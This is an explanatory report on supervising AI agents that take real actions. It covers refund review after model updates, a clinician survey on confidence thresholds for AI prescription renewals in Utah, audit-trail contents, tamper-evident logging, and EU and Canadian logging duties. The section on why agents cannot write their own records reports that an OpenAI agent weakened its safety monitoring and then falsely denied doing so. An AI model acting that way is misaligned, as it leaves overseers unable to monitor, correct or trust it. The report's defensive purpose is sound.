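Restarting means reviewing another 3,000 refunds, which at ten minutes each takes 500 hours and costs $15,000. Few shops would pay that every time a supplier updates its model. A cheaper first step is to run the new version on old claims, with payments switched off, and have employees review only the decisions that changed. This test doesn't cover kinds of claims missing from the old set, so a short period of full review is still sensible.

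### What prescribers want

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs. About two-thirds (67.4%) would not permit AI agents to prescribe without a calibrated confidence threshold. On safety relative to an agent that never escalates, they rated an agent with a calibrated threshold 3.71 out of 5 and one with an uncalibrated threshold 2.06. They apparently consider an uncalibrated threshold less safe than none, perhaps because it gives false reassurance.

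The threshold alone would not persuade most of the clinicians. Only 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs without sign-off for patients without complex conditions, and 14% supported it for patients with such conditions. Support for new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs was 5% or less. Utah chose the type of task that clinicians object to least, but its list also includes blood thinners, which many of them might consider high-risk.

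Doctronic's agreement requires escalation when a case is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. These triggers are useful, but they do not provide the calibrated confidence that the clinicians asked for. Such calibration may be hard to achieve, because agents' stated confidence has often been too high in tests.

The survey also covered what a clinician should see after an escalation. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71% of respondents wanted the agent to list the options. When the agent had seen too few similar patients, 47% wanted it to make no recommendation and 37% still wanted the options. An agent that has never seen a certain kind of damage claim could likewise give the employee the photographs without suggesting a decision that might bias them.

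Only 5.3% thought AI companies should set the threshold, while about 60% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body. In Utah, the company can propose benchmarks, but the state must approve them.

Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues think the results probably lean negative. The survey measures what clinicians would accept, which may differ from what is safe. LaRocco and colleagues argue that an agent meeting their conditions would resemble closely supervised decision support more than an autonomous prescriber.

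### What an audit trail must hold

Once people stop reviewing every action, the shop depends on its records to find out who did what. The audit trail for each refund should contain at least the following:

| Entry | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message, the order number and the time | Did anyone ask for this refund? |
| Versions | The model, the prompt and the returns policy in force | Did an update cause the error? |
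| Tool calls and their arguments | Refund tool, order 8841, $180 | What did the agent try to do? |
| Authority | The agent's own identity, the clerk it acted for, the $200 limit | Did it have permission? |
| Approval | What the employee saw, what they chose and when | Could the employee have noticed the error? |
| Result | The payment system's reply and transaction number | Did the money move? |

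To trace an error later, a shop needs a record of what the employee saw on the approval screen, as well as who approved the action. Suppose the agent sent $180 for an $18 kettle. If the screen showed $18, the screen was at fault, but if it showed $180, the employee missed the error. The shop can't tell which happened from "approved by" and a name alone.

Every renewal in Utah carries a licensed doctor's name, but the name can mislead here too, because the doctor may have approved the renewal only through a protocol that doctors set for the system. In the second phase, a pharmacist could receive a prescription in the name of a doctor who has never looked at the case. The record should therefore state whether a doctor reviewed that renewal before it went out.

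### Why the agent can't write its own record

The software that carries out an action should record it, and the agent should have no permission to edit or delete the entry. An agent's own account may be false. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), ABC News reported on an OpenAI agent that weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. The shop should still keep the agent's explanation as a clue to why it acted, but separately from the record of its actions.

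Tallam proposes a tamper-evident record, in which any later change can be detected. One common method adds to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. However, this method can't reveal an action that nobody recorded.

Missing entries are a practical problem. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal training in software. One automated audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 931 of the shop's 1,000 checks passed, 19 failed and 50 never finished, a report calculated that way would give a pass rate of 98%, although only 93% of the checks had passed.

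The simplest protection is to compare records from different systems. If the bank shows 1,000 refunds and the audit trail shows 950, the shop knows that 50 are missing from the trail. The operator in the case study also recreated known failures to see whether the checks would catch them. This case covers only one operator, but the same failures could easily happen elsewhere.

### Logging duties in the EU and Canada

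Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act, these duties apply from December 2027.

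The Act mostly states what the logs are for and lets the developer decide what to record. However, logs for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data must include who verified each match. The log for an agent that decides benefit claims could therefore comply without including a copy of what the approver saw.

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires federal departments to document the decisions of automated systems, monitor the outcomes on a schedule, and keep the data a system uses and produces traceable. If the software is proprietary, the department must also keep every released version. This is unusually helpful for an investigation, because a version number is of little use if nobody can run the old version. A department whose agent calls a model on a supplier's servers may find this requirement hard to meet.

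Utah requires Doctronic to log every decision point and report to the state each month. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also expects companies to tell the public which phase a pilot is in and when it moved between phases. With those dates, an outsider could check whether complaints rose after a reduction in review.

### What logs can't do

Even a perfect log of a wrong payment gives the shop the transaction number but not the money. To get the money back, the shop still needs a hold on the payment or a customer willing to return it. A log of a harmful prescription renewal helps even less if the patient has already taken the drug.

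Logs are also useful only if someone reads them. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach but didn't discover it until weeks later. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop would log 365,000 a year, far more than an employee could read. Software can search for patterns such as repeated refunds to one account, but a named employee should be responsible for acting on what it finds and have the authority to stop the agent.
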